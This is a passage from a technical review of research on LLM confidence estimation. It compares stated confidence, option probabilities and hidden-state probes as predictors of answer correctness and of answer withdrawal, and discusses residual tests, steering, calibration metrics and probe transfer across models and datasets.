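The gap for stated confidence averages +0.16 over all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, including the reasoning models. The average for option probability is close to zero, although its gaps for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA are clearly above zero. The 46 values are not independent, because the same answers and ratings appear under both withdrawal prompts, but the direction of the stated-confidence gap is consistent. It also holds under the neutral prompt, which cut GPT-4o's withdrawals on SimpleQA from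 72% to 35%.

A positive gap does not by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness, as Kumaran acknowledges. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates half its answers 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and withdraws every answer rated 0.6. Its confidence predicts withdrawal with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because 60% of the answers rated 0.6 are right and 10% of those rated 0.9 are wrong. The gap of 0.30 is larger than any in the table, even though the model's confidence is a calibrated estimate of correctness.

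A gap is also to be expected, because the model computes its decision from the text in its context, while correctness depends on facts the model may never have learned.

### The residual test

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of stated confidence $c$. In both, the model withdraws an answer when $c$ falls below a threshold.

$$\text{Account 1: } c = z_T + \text{noise} \qquad\qquad \text{Account 2: } c = z_T + z_D$$

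The signal $z_T$ tends to be higher for correct answers, and $z_D$ is an inclination, unrelated to correctness, to keep or withdraw an answer. Nobody can observe $z_T$ directly, so Kumaran uses option probability as a proxy. He fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from option probability, then tests what the residual predicts. He expects it to predict neither correctness nor withdrawal under the first account, and only withdrawal under the second.

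For the phrase ratings, the residual predicted withdrawal in all eight cases, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, ranging from 0.40 to 0.58. The ratings' power to predict withdrawal after the subtraction varied a lot. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's phrase ratings kept about 90% of that power, while GPT-4o's kept 17%. GPT-4o's numerical ratings kept 52%.

Kumaran also did the reverse subtraction, removing from option probability the part that the phrase ratings predict. The remainder still had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for withdrawal. The two remainders differed in how well they predicted correctness, but not reliably in how well they predicted withdrawal.

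### What the residual could be

The equations for the two accounts differ only in the name of the last term. If a model withdraws an answer whenever $c$ is low, noise that lowers $c$ also causes withdrawals. Suppose the option probability is 0.6 for every answer, the noise adds or subtracts 0.2 at random, and the model withdraws answers when $c$ is below 0.6. Then $c$ is either 0.8 or 0.4, and the model withdraws the answers at 0.4. The residual is pure noise, yet it predicts withdrawal perfectly without predicting correctness at all. Kumaran expects this result only from the second account. His prediction for the first account holds only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision to withdraw.

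The test shows that the rating and the decision share an influence that option probability does not capture. That influence might be a readiness to commit to an answer, or it might equally be a mistake about correctness that the model makes twice. For example, a model might judge its answers but do so badly, overrating any option that repeats a word from the question. It would give such options high confidence and keep them, so the residual would predict its decisions but not whether its answers are correct.

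The rating and the decision could share errors because their prompts are so similar. Both open with the question, the options and the words "Your previous answer", while option probability comes from a different request. Gemma's two ratings of the same TriviaQA answers showed that part of any rating is specific to the prompt's layout, and some of that part would carry over to the decision. One way to separate the explanations would be to tell the model, before it rates an answer, that errors have serious consequences. The rating should then fall if it reflects readiness to commit, but not if it estimates correctness.

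Kumaran emphasizes the residuals whose AUROC for correctness falls below 0.5, which he calls an active reversal. Coarse ratings can produce such values without any reversal, as one of his own cases shows. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave 98.6% of its answers a numerical confidence of 100. Subtracting a line that rises gently with option probability from a nearly constant rating leaves residuals that mostly rank answers in reverse order of option probability. Option probability has an AUROC of about 0.79 for correctness and 0.82 for withdrawal, so reversing it should give about 0.21 and 0.18. The residuals' AUROCs were 0.215 and 0.177.

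Kumaran sets this case aside as degenerate, but a weaker form of the same effect can occur wherever a model uses few ratings. It probably explains part of the 0.40 and 0.41 for Gemma 4's phrase ratings. An imperfect baseline would have the opposite effect, leaving the residual with a spurious positive link to correctness, so a value near 0.5 could result from both errors at once.

His joint regressions are more reliable on this point because they do not rank answers by a residual. Option probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, while the verbal ratings uniquely accounted for a median of 2%. The largest unique shares for phrase ratings were 13% for Gemma 3 and 11% for Qwen 3, both on MMLU-Pro. The regressions explained little of the variation in correctness, so even 13% of the explained part is small. The evidence therefore still supports the finding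 that stated confidence added little, but not the reversal.

Multiple choice also makes an evaluation of fit harder to detect. The model processes the options before it answers, so the option probabilities already reflect a comparison between them. On SimpleQA, between 76% and 84% of the wrong answers were a decoy designed to resemble the true answer. Checking whether an answer is the right kind of thing, such as a publisher rather than a novelist, would seldom catch these errors. And because the answers are single digits, option probability avoids the competition between wordings that makes sequence likelihood a poor guide to open answers. Stated confidence would have more to add to a weaker baseline like sequence likelihood.

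### Reasoning models

Four models that reason before they answer, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B, give a first look at such a case. They answered the same two question sets, plus SuperGPQA-hard, which covers specialist subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions with free-form answers. The gap between predicting withdrawal and predicting correctness was again positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where stated confidence hardly predicted withdrawal.

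Option probabilities were available in seven cases, and stated confidence was the better guide to correctness in four of them.

| Model and questions | AUROC for correctness, stated confidence | AUROC for correctness, option probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemini, SuperGPQA-hard | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Gemini, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 |
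| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3, SuperGPQA-hard | 0.64 | 0.56 |

In six of the seven, stated confidence alone accounted for more than half of the explained variation in correctness. The part that option probability leaves unexplained tracks correctness here, at least weakly. Kumaran attributes the change to a poor baseline. After a long chain of reasoning, a model has usually settled on an option and gives it a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, he got a usable value by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking the model for its current answer. On SuperGPQA-hard this gave an AUROC of about 0.52, close to chance, so he used the probability after the full reasoning instead.

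That explanation is plausible, but it limits the main conclusion. Kumaran finds that the residual also predicts withdrawal in reasoning models, typically keeping about 87% of its predictive power. The finding that the residual is unrelated to correctness comes only from the models that answered without reasoning.

### How the baseline changes the winner

The probability of an answer also depends on the text that comes before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measures this effect in five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. Each model answered and stated its confidence in a single reply. The researchers then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, placed the answer after different prompts, and measured the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time. Stated confidence therefore had the same average AUROC, 0.702, with every prompt.

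| Text before the answer | Average AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 |
| The original prompt, asking for a guess and its probability | 0.757 |

Stated confidence does much better than token probability in the first two rows and worse in the last two. Moving the word "Answer:" made little difference, but changing the instruction made a large one, probably because a chat model given a bare question often starts with a full sentence. A one-word answer then gets a low probability even when the model can answer correctly. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt.

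Switching between the bare question and the original prompt changed which signal was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only changes too large to be chance. Comparing the signals by ECE also gave 8 changes. Which prompt gave the better calibrated token probability depended on the model's accuracy. With the original prompt, token probability was overconfident in every combination. It was still better calibrated than with the bare question in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half its answers right, but in none where it got fewer right. No combination showed a clear change in the better signal between the instruction to give a short guess and the original prompt.

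How much stated confidence appears to add depends on how token probability is measured. If a researcher reads token probability after a bare question, its AUROC is 0.568, so almost any sensible signal will appear to add new information about correctness. Kumaran's models without reasoning, however, had to reply with a single digit, which is close to the best case for token probability.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* finds that other details of the procedure also matter in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, its five main models stated confidences 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and they were still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On four easier datasets, sometimes stated confidence had the lower ECE and sometimes token probability did. Changing how the option probabilities were rescaled shifted ECE by 0.149 on average,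 enough to reverse many close comparisons.

A model may also fail to give a rating that can be scored. With one wording of the task, Mistral-7B gave a usable number for only 0.2% of film reviews. Averaging over wordings would hide this failure, and dropping unreadable replies would leave an unrepresentative set of answers to compare.

### The decision in Gemma's activations

Kumaran also looked for the source of the shared influence inside the two Gemma models. On SimpleQA, he recorded Gemma 4's activations at the post-answer position, before any request to keep or withdraw the answer. A linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.82 for the two ratings and option probability combined. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as those three signals combined. At the end of the question, before the options, the probes reached 0.68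 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appears after the model has processed the options and its answer.

The decision probe's output formed two clusters, holding 84% and 16% of the answers, almost exactly the shares that Gemma kept and withdrew. A probe fitted to separate two groups tends to produce such clusters, so they add little evidence beyond the AUROC. The weights of the two probes were nearly perpendicular, but this is also weak evidence because most pairs of random directions are nearly perpendicular.

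Gemma 3 gave similar figures, 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness. The decision probe's lead over the combined signals is probably at most about 0.16, because the phrase ratings alone reach an AUROC of 0.79 on the same questions. Kumaran puts the lead at nearly 0.30, based on an AUROC of 0.65 for the combined signals.

These probes show that whether Gemma will keep an answer is largely determined before it is asked to decide. They don't show that the internal state they read represents commitment instead of correctness. Suppose a model estimated correctness as well as it could and withdrew answers with low estimates. Its internal state would predict its decisions almost perfectly, but would predict whether answers were correct only as well as its estimates were accurate.

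### Steering the decision

Changing the activations can show whether signals of this kind affect the decision. *Causal Evidence* did this first, in Gemma 3 27B, with "withdraw" as an option alongside four answers. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to withdrawing and 25 on which the preference was slight, and used the difference in average activations between the two sets as a steering direction. Gemma withdrew 28% of its answers without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

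They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from withdrawing to the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% is hard to interpret because the steering direction comes from the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of withdrawing, and the measure of shifted confidence uses the same two probabilities. Adding the direction would change the rate of withdrawal even if the direction represented only a preference for or against option 5.

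The same paper found that stated confidence predicted withdrawal even after accounting for option probability and question difficulty. This held in all four models it analysed, including DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, although stated confidence was the poorer guide to correctness. Kumaran's later study aimed to explain this result.

His steering experiment in Gemma 4 avoids part of the problem because its directions come from activations recorded before any option to withdraw existed. One direction separates answers with high and low stated confidence, and the other those with high and low option probability. He removed from each direction the component along the other, then added what remained at the point where Gemma makes its decision. Steering towards low confidence with what remained of the stated-confidence direction raised the rate of withdrawal, while steering towards high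 confidence had a smaller effect. Gemma 4 withdrew only 15% of its answers without steering, which left little room for a reduction.

The option-probability remainder also changed the rate of withdrawal, so both kinds of information seem able to affect the decision. A comparison with random directions of the same size would show how much of either shift is specific to confidence. Kumaran did not attempt the separation in Gemma 3, where the two directions were much closer, with a cosine of about 0.80 compared with 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4. Stated confidence and option probability therefore look much less distinct in Gemma 3.

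### Does the rating depend on the answer?

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* cites Seo and colleagues (2026) for the finding that stated confidence can be largely independent of the answer. Its own tests on small models partly support this. When another answer replaced the model's own, stated confidence barely separated the correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and it changed with how the correct answer was written. It also favoured the model's own wrong answers, although the model was not told who had written them.

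These ratings depend on the answer, since a model that favors its own wrong answer is still responding to it, but they are insensitive to whether a plausible answer is true. Similarly, in the substitution tests by Zhao and colleagues, two 3-billion-parameter models did not reliably become more confident when the true answer replaced a wrong one.

The strongest evidence that the unexplained part of stated confidence does track correctness comes from Gemma 3 27B. Most of its ratings changed when later tokens had no access to the answer, and it rated wrong answers lower the less plausible they were. This can be consistent with the evidence for near-independence, because a model's ratings may be lower for answers of the wrong kind without distinguishing a correct name from an incorrect name of the same kind. Model size may also matter, since the evidence for near-independence comes mostly from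 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only the apparent author of an answer. They showed six open models a multiple-choice question and one of its options, placed the option in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked for a confidence rating. On average, ratings were higher when the option appeared as the model's own, by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. The effect varied widely, and with phrases it was 0.46 for Qwen3 30B but 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B.

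The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong, and the model would never have chosen many of them. The result therefore reflects who appears to be speaking rather than the model sticking to a choice it really made.

They recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which lowered the ECE for nearly every model and method. ECE can fall without any improvement in judgment. If one of four options is correct, the average accuracy is 25%, so a model that rates every option 0.8 has an ECE of 0.55. Lowering every rating to 0.6 cuts the ECE to 0.35, but the ratings still don't separate correct options from incorrect ones. An equal boost to confidence in all of a model's answers would also leave its AUROC unchanged. A boost could contribute to Kumaran's residual only if it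 were larger for some answers than for others.

### A default of high confidence

Part of a rating may come from a general preference for high numbers. Zhao and colleagues measured this preference as the average raw score of ratings from 70 to 99 minus that of ratings from 0 to 30. They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to it. In Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

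The search for these connections used only wrong answers for which substituting the true answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. The connections therefore explain cases in which the model gives its own error higher confidence than the true answer. However, changing the main components affected ratings in general. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it reduced the ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama.

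Llama's low ECE may mean that the intervention replaced a uniformly high confidence with a uniformly low one, which is better calibrated but doesn't help find errors. Zhao and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that is right 20% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 20% has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Llama's scores were close to these, at 0.018 and 0.161. A gentler version of the intervention had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146, so it probably preserved some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

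*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compares a numerical rating with a decision to abstain in Qwen3-4B, using small logic puzzles. In one example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and the only clue is that it is not in the white one. Asked whether it is in the blue box, a model should say that it might be. On such puzzles, Qwen wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of its worded answers. When it had the option of saying "I don't know", it failed to abstain in 27% of cases. It gave the top confidence score of 5 in 80% of cases.

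Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 internal features that pushed the model towards words such as "might", and amplified them on the puzzles it had got wrong. With the features at three times their normal strength, the model said "I don't know" in 30 of the 82 cases where it had failed to abstain. Only 1 of 241 top scores dropped below 5.

If abstaining and rating depended on the same state, as Kumaran proposes, both should have changed. But at least in this small model, making it more willing to withhold an answer barely changed its numerical confidence. The scores may have been too extreme to shift, since the model gave a rating of 5 an average probability of 0.95 on these puzzles.

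## What probes of hidden states add

A model's activations, which papers usually call hidden states, may contain information about an answer that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer is correct. Kumaran's correctness probe for Gemma 4 did about as well as stated confidence and option probability combined, yet many papers report that probes beat token probabilities by a wide margin. Most of these papers score each signal separately, and studies that fit the signals together usually find much smaller gains.

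### Building a correctness probe

Researchers have a model answer thousands of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. They then run the model over each question and answer and save the activations at one token and one layer. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.1. Then $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, not the language model.

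Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, use this kind of probe as a baseline. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, they fitted the weights on 10,000 answers, chose the layer using another 1,000, and tested the probe on 17,944 more. Its AUROC on the test answers was 0.762. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the network.

All answers to one question have to be in the same set, either training or test, or the probe can succeed by recognising the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that a mistake of this kind inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

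Probes depend heavily on their labels. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested features of the activations that need no labels, such as their overall size. In three models, the best of these features had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62, while the best probes trained on labels reached 0.76 to 0.89.

Azaria and Mitchell argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) that a classifier trained on activations should be a more reliable guide to truth than the probability of a sentence, which also depends on the sentence's length and the frequency of its words. Their probe, SAPLMA, is a small neural network that takes the activations at the last token of a statement as input. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth.

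Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced the results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the average accuracy was 0.83 in both studies. But most of the false statements came from random substitutions, such as giving hydrogen an atomic number of 34, and some were absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion").

The probe did worse on 245 sentences that another model, OPT-6.7B, had written. In the reproduction, the last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.77 but an accuracy of only 0.64, which rose to 0.73 with a threshold chosen for the new sentences. The probe's ranking therefore carried over better than its probabilities. The best layer also moved from the middle of the network to the end.

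In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that probes detect errors better when they read the exact answer token rather than the last token. In the reply "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine", the exact answer token is "Paris", which comes well before the end.

### Training on semantic entropy instead

A probe can also learn to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) saves the activations from one greedy answer to each question, then samples ten more answers and computes their semantic entropy. It divides the questions into low-entropy and high-entropy groups at the threshold that minimizes the variation in entropy within the groups. For example, entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 1.3 and 1.5 would split between 0.2 and 1.3. It then trains a logistic regression to predict a question's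 group from the saved activations.

Training a semantic entropy probe requires sampled answers but no answer key, and the trained probe needs only one answer. Kossen and colleagues found that these probes carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, although drawing ten samples still worked better than either. They suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts.

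A semantic entropy probe estimates a first-order signal, so it should miss errors that the model makes every time, just like semantic entropy itself. A correctness probe could in principle learn to catch repeated errors, because its training labels mark them as wrong.

### Why separate scores can mislead

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAPLMA with perplexity on several data sets. The table shows the AUROCs for TriviaQA and for HaluEval, which was built to test hallucination detectors.

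| Model | HaluEval, perplexity | HaluEval, SAPLMA | TriviaQA, perplexity | TriviaQA, SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

For Gemma-2, the probe beats perplexity by 0.26 on HaluEval but only matches it on TriviaQA. The size of the lead also depends on the baseline. On HaluEval, length-normalized entropy reached 0.75, only 0.07 below the probe.

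Equal scores don't show how much the probe adds to the other signal. On TriviaQA, combining the two signals would still give 0.78 if they ranked Gemma-2's answers identically, but about 0.86 if each followed a bell curve and their errors were independent.

A further problem with HaluEval is that ChatGPT wrote its answer pairs. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) built a score only from the wording of the false and reference answers, and it reached 0.98 on HaluEval. This score could not serve as a detector because it uses the reference answer, but it suggests that the two kinds of answer differ in style, and a probe may learn the style. On HaluBench, the same score was at chance while SAPLMA still reached 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B, so such style differences do not explain every good result.

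*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports an even larger gap. On individual tokens in long factual texts, perplexity scored 0.46 and a linear probe scored 0.90. For each probe, however, the paper lists AUROC and accuracy as identical to four decimal places, which is probably a reporting error.

### Fitting probes and baselines together

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) directly measured how much probes of hidden states add, using two cybersecurity tasks, one of them multiple choice. In the other, a model had to give the catalogue identifier for a described attack technique or software weakness, and they counted identifiers missing from the catalogue as errors.

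Their baseline combines five kinds of information: the answer given, its format, its text, the question, and confidence signals. The confidence signals include token probabilities, agreement between samples and, for the identifier task, stated confidence. They fit a separate logistic regression to each kind and combine the five predictions in another regression. They then add a sixth prediction, from a probe, and measure the change on questions not used for fitting.

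| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The probe scored higher on identifiers than on multiple choice, but it added much less on identifiers because the baseline was already almost perfect. For Qwen, the identifier string alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

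The gain also shrank, from 0.060 to 0.039, when the baseline included the explanations Llama tended to give with its multiple-choice answers. The text features were only counts of words and short character sequences, so a baseline that extracted more information from the same text might reduce the gain further.

A combined baseline can also be worse than one of its parts, which makes any addition look more useful than it is. Li and colleagues therefore checked that theirs was not clearly worse than any single kind of information. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts how sensitive a model is to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, rather than correctness. Adding activations to its combined baseline raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, though the interval for the gain just includes zero. Entropy alone scored 0.727, so about a third of the gain only brought the combined baseline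 up to the level of entropy.

Kirin's study used a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. On school mathematics problems, length and token confidence together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.745 for activations alone and 0.797 for all three together. Kirin later found two flaws in this test. The point where the text was cut off depended on the correct answer, and many answers counted as wrong only because the model had run out of tokens.

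A cleaner test used logic puzzles and only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from replies that had not yet stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On another 1,164 questions, Kirin added simple facts about the question to the baseline. Adding activations to that baseline raised the score by about 0.05, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero improvement.

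Question difficulty cannot explain all of the probe's signal. Across 73 pairs of the model's answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. But a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well, so the visible text contained much of the information. Once several finished samples were available, adding the early probe to their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about which questions to leave unanswered.

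Other joint comparisons gave mixed results. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points more accurately than the best prompt features, a difference within the noise. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a clear gain over eleven features of a model's written reasoning, such as how often it backtracked. Neither baseline is as broad as the one that includes agreement between samples.

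*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* also gives a reason to expect probes to improve predictions of correctness only slightly. A model's activations must contain its decision to refuse a question, since they produce that decision. But whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. This fits Kumaran's results, in which a probe of Gemma 4 predicted the decision to withdraw an answer far better than it predicted correctness.

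### Truth, plausible text and recall

A probe trained to predict correctness may learn anything that correlates with correctness in its training data, possibly including fluency. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear regression could recover much of a text's average log-probability from the activations at its last token. A correctness probe could therefore be relying partly on sequence likelihood.

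In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes for truth only track how probable the text is. They trained control probes on text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, where truth was not at issue. These probes were generally poor at separating true from false statements, especially where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones, as with some negated sentences. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so they must have used something beyond the probability of the text.

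A probe that separates true statements from false ones may not be detecting truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements often failed on negated versions of similar statements. They also argued that a probe could track another property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed. A dataset of obvious facts and random falsehoods cannot show which of the two properties a probe tracks.

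To make the falsehoods harder to spot, Servedio and colleagues substituted other values into each true statement and favoured the false versions with the lowest perplexity under the tested model. They dropped facts that the model ranked low, since it probably hadn't learned them. They conclude that the earlier findings hold in part, but that probes still work poorly on text the models generate themselves.

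Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. A model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training data often links him to that city. The same association leads it to answer correctly that he studied there. When asked where the obscure Brenda Johnston was born, it has no learned association to recall and guesses Portland.

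To separate these errors, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts. They blocked attention from the person or thing in the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. They then trained and tested detectors on each type of error, mixed with correct answers.

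| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of last-token activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Almost any signal can detect unassociated errors, but associated errors look much like correct answers. Mistral's answer that J.K. Rowling published her own book is probably an associated error. The probe's lead over answer probability is larger for associated errors (0.20) than for unassociated ones (0.07), which might suggest that activations help most when fluency signals fail to detect an error.

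The way the researchers sorted the errors makes that lead hard to interpret. Every associated error relied on the subject more than the average correct answer did, while many correct answers fell below the average. If half of the correct answers fell below it and the other half relied on the subject as much as the associated errors did, a signal that measured only this reliance would reach an AUROC of 0.75 without any information about truth. The attention probe's score of 0.58 suggests that this shortcut is hard to use, but the design doesn't rule it out.

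The last token in this study also appears to be the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. If so, the probe could not detect any evaluation the model makes after writing its answer. Running the same test at the post-answer position would show whether associated errors are easier to detect once the model has processed the finished answer.

### Reading the activations of another model

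If a probe detects private self-knowledge, it should work best on the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one probe on its own activations and others on the other models' activations, all to predict whether that model would answer correctly. On complete test sets, the best probe trained on another model did about as well as the model's own probe for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics.

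The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one model would answer correctly could also predict whether the other would. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting its correctness on factual questions, and no advantage in mathematics.

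This selection puts the outside probe at a disadvantage because signs that the outside model will succeed are now misleading. The 5% may therefore overstate the private information. But the disadvantage could arise only if activations contained some information about the model's own success, so the result is still evidence that such information exists. The probes use only the question, so this information cannot be a judgment of a finished answer.

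Mrykhin and Malykh trained each probe on one model's finished answers to TriviaQA questions and then tested it on other models' answers. Qwen3 32B, the largest model they tried, was usually the best detector, even for answers another model had written. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026), even a smaller observer model's activations could locate the first token of a false passage as well as or better than the activations of the model that wrote it. Such tokens are rare, and one of the three test sets had only 57.

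*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether a reply is supported by passages supplied with the question. A separate observer model processes the passages, question and reply without generating any text, and a logistic regression classifies the reply from the observer's average activations over it. Four observers had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, a set of replies from six models. Leaving one of the six models out of training lowered AUROC by only about 0.02.

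When the researchers asked the same observers directly whether the reply contained unsupported content, the AUROCs were only 0.418 to 0.728. The activations evidently held information that was missing from the observers' answers. However, the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled replies, while the observers answered without such training, so the labels also explain some of the difference.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu got a very different result on RAGTruth, where all 22 of their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They used 500 replies and kept a fifth for testing, which left about 400 to train on, while their own probe had 49,164 inputs for the largest model. The shortage of training data probably explains much of the disagreement.

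An outside observer has no access to the computation that produced an answer, so in Fleming and Daw's terms it is judging somebody else's performance. When it detects errors as well as a probe of the model's own activations does, the simplest explanation is that both rely on the text and on general knowledge. Equal accuracy is therefore evidence against self-knowledge as the main source of the signal, but the signal can still be a judgment of answer quality. An observer can also check answers from models whose activations are not public, and a larger observer may know facts that the first model does not.

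### Transfer to new data sets

Probes often fail on new kinds of questions. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe of Gemma 3 12B on two of three data sets and tested it on the third. The AUROC was 0.55 on trivia, 0.57 on mathematics and 0.51 on medical multiple choice. Their linear probes of Qwen3 8B scored 0.70 to 0.78 when training and test questions came from the same set.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, show a similar pattern with a simpler probe. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers over 50 school science questions to get a direction, then chose the option whose activations lay furthest along it. On biology questions, this was about 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing by log-probability in two of three small models, and 5 points more accurate in the third. On a sentence-completion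 task, it was 11 to 27 points less accurate in all three.

The direction also failed when the format changed. The researchers had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to pick one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which is a reason for caution about its larger claims for activations.

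Orgad and colleagues likewise found that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall, but not between very different tasks. According to Li, Ma and Wang, that study also found that transferred probes did little better than a baseline built from the model's output scores. Token probabilities and agreement between samples require no training, so they avoid this kind of failure, although their accuracy also varies between data sets.

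Retraining a correctness probe for each new use requires new answers labeled as correct or incorrect. A semantic entropy probe can be easier to adapt because its labels come from the model's own samples, but it estimates only how much the answers vary in meaning.

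## Answer length as a confound

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so a probe or a stated confidence can predict errors just by tracking answer length. Length is then a confound that makes the signal look like a judgment of the answer. It also affects token probabilities and many methods for grading answers, so it can distort both the uncertainty measure and the correctness labels used to evaluate it.

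### What dividing by length does

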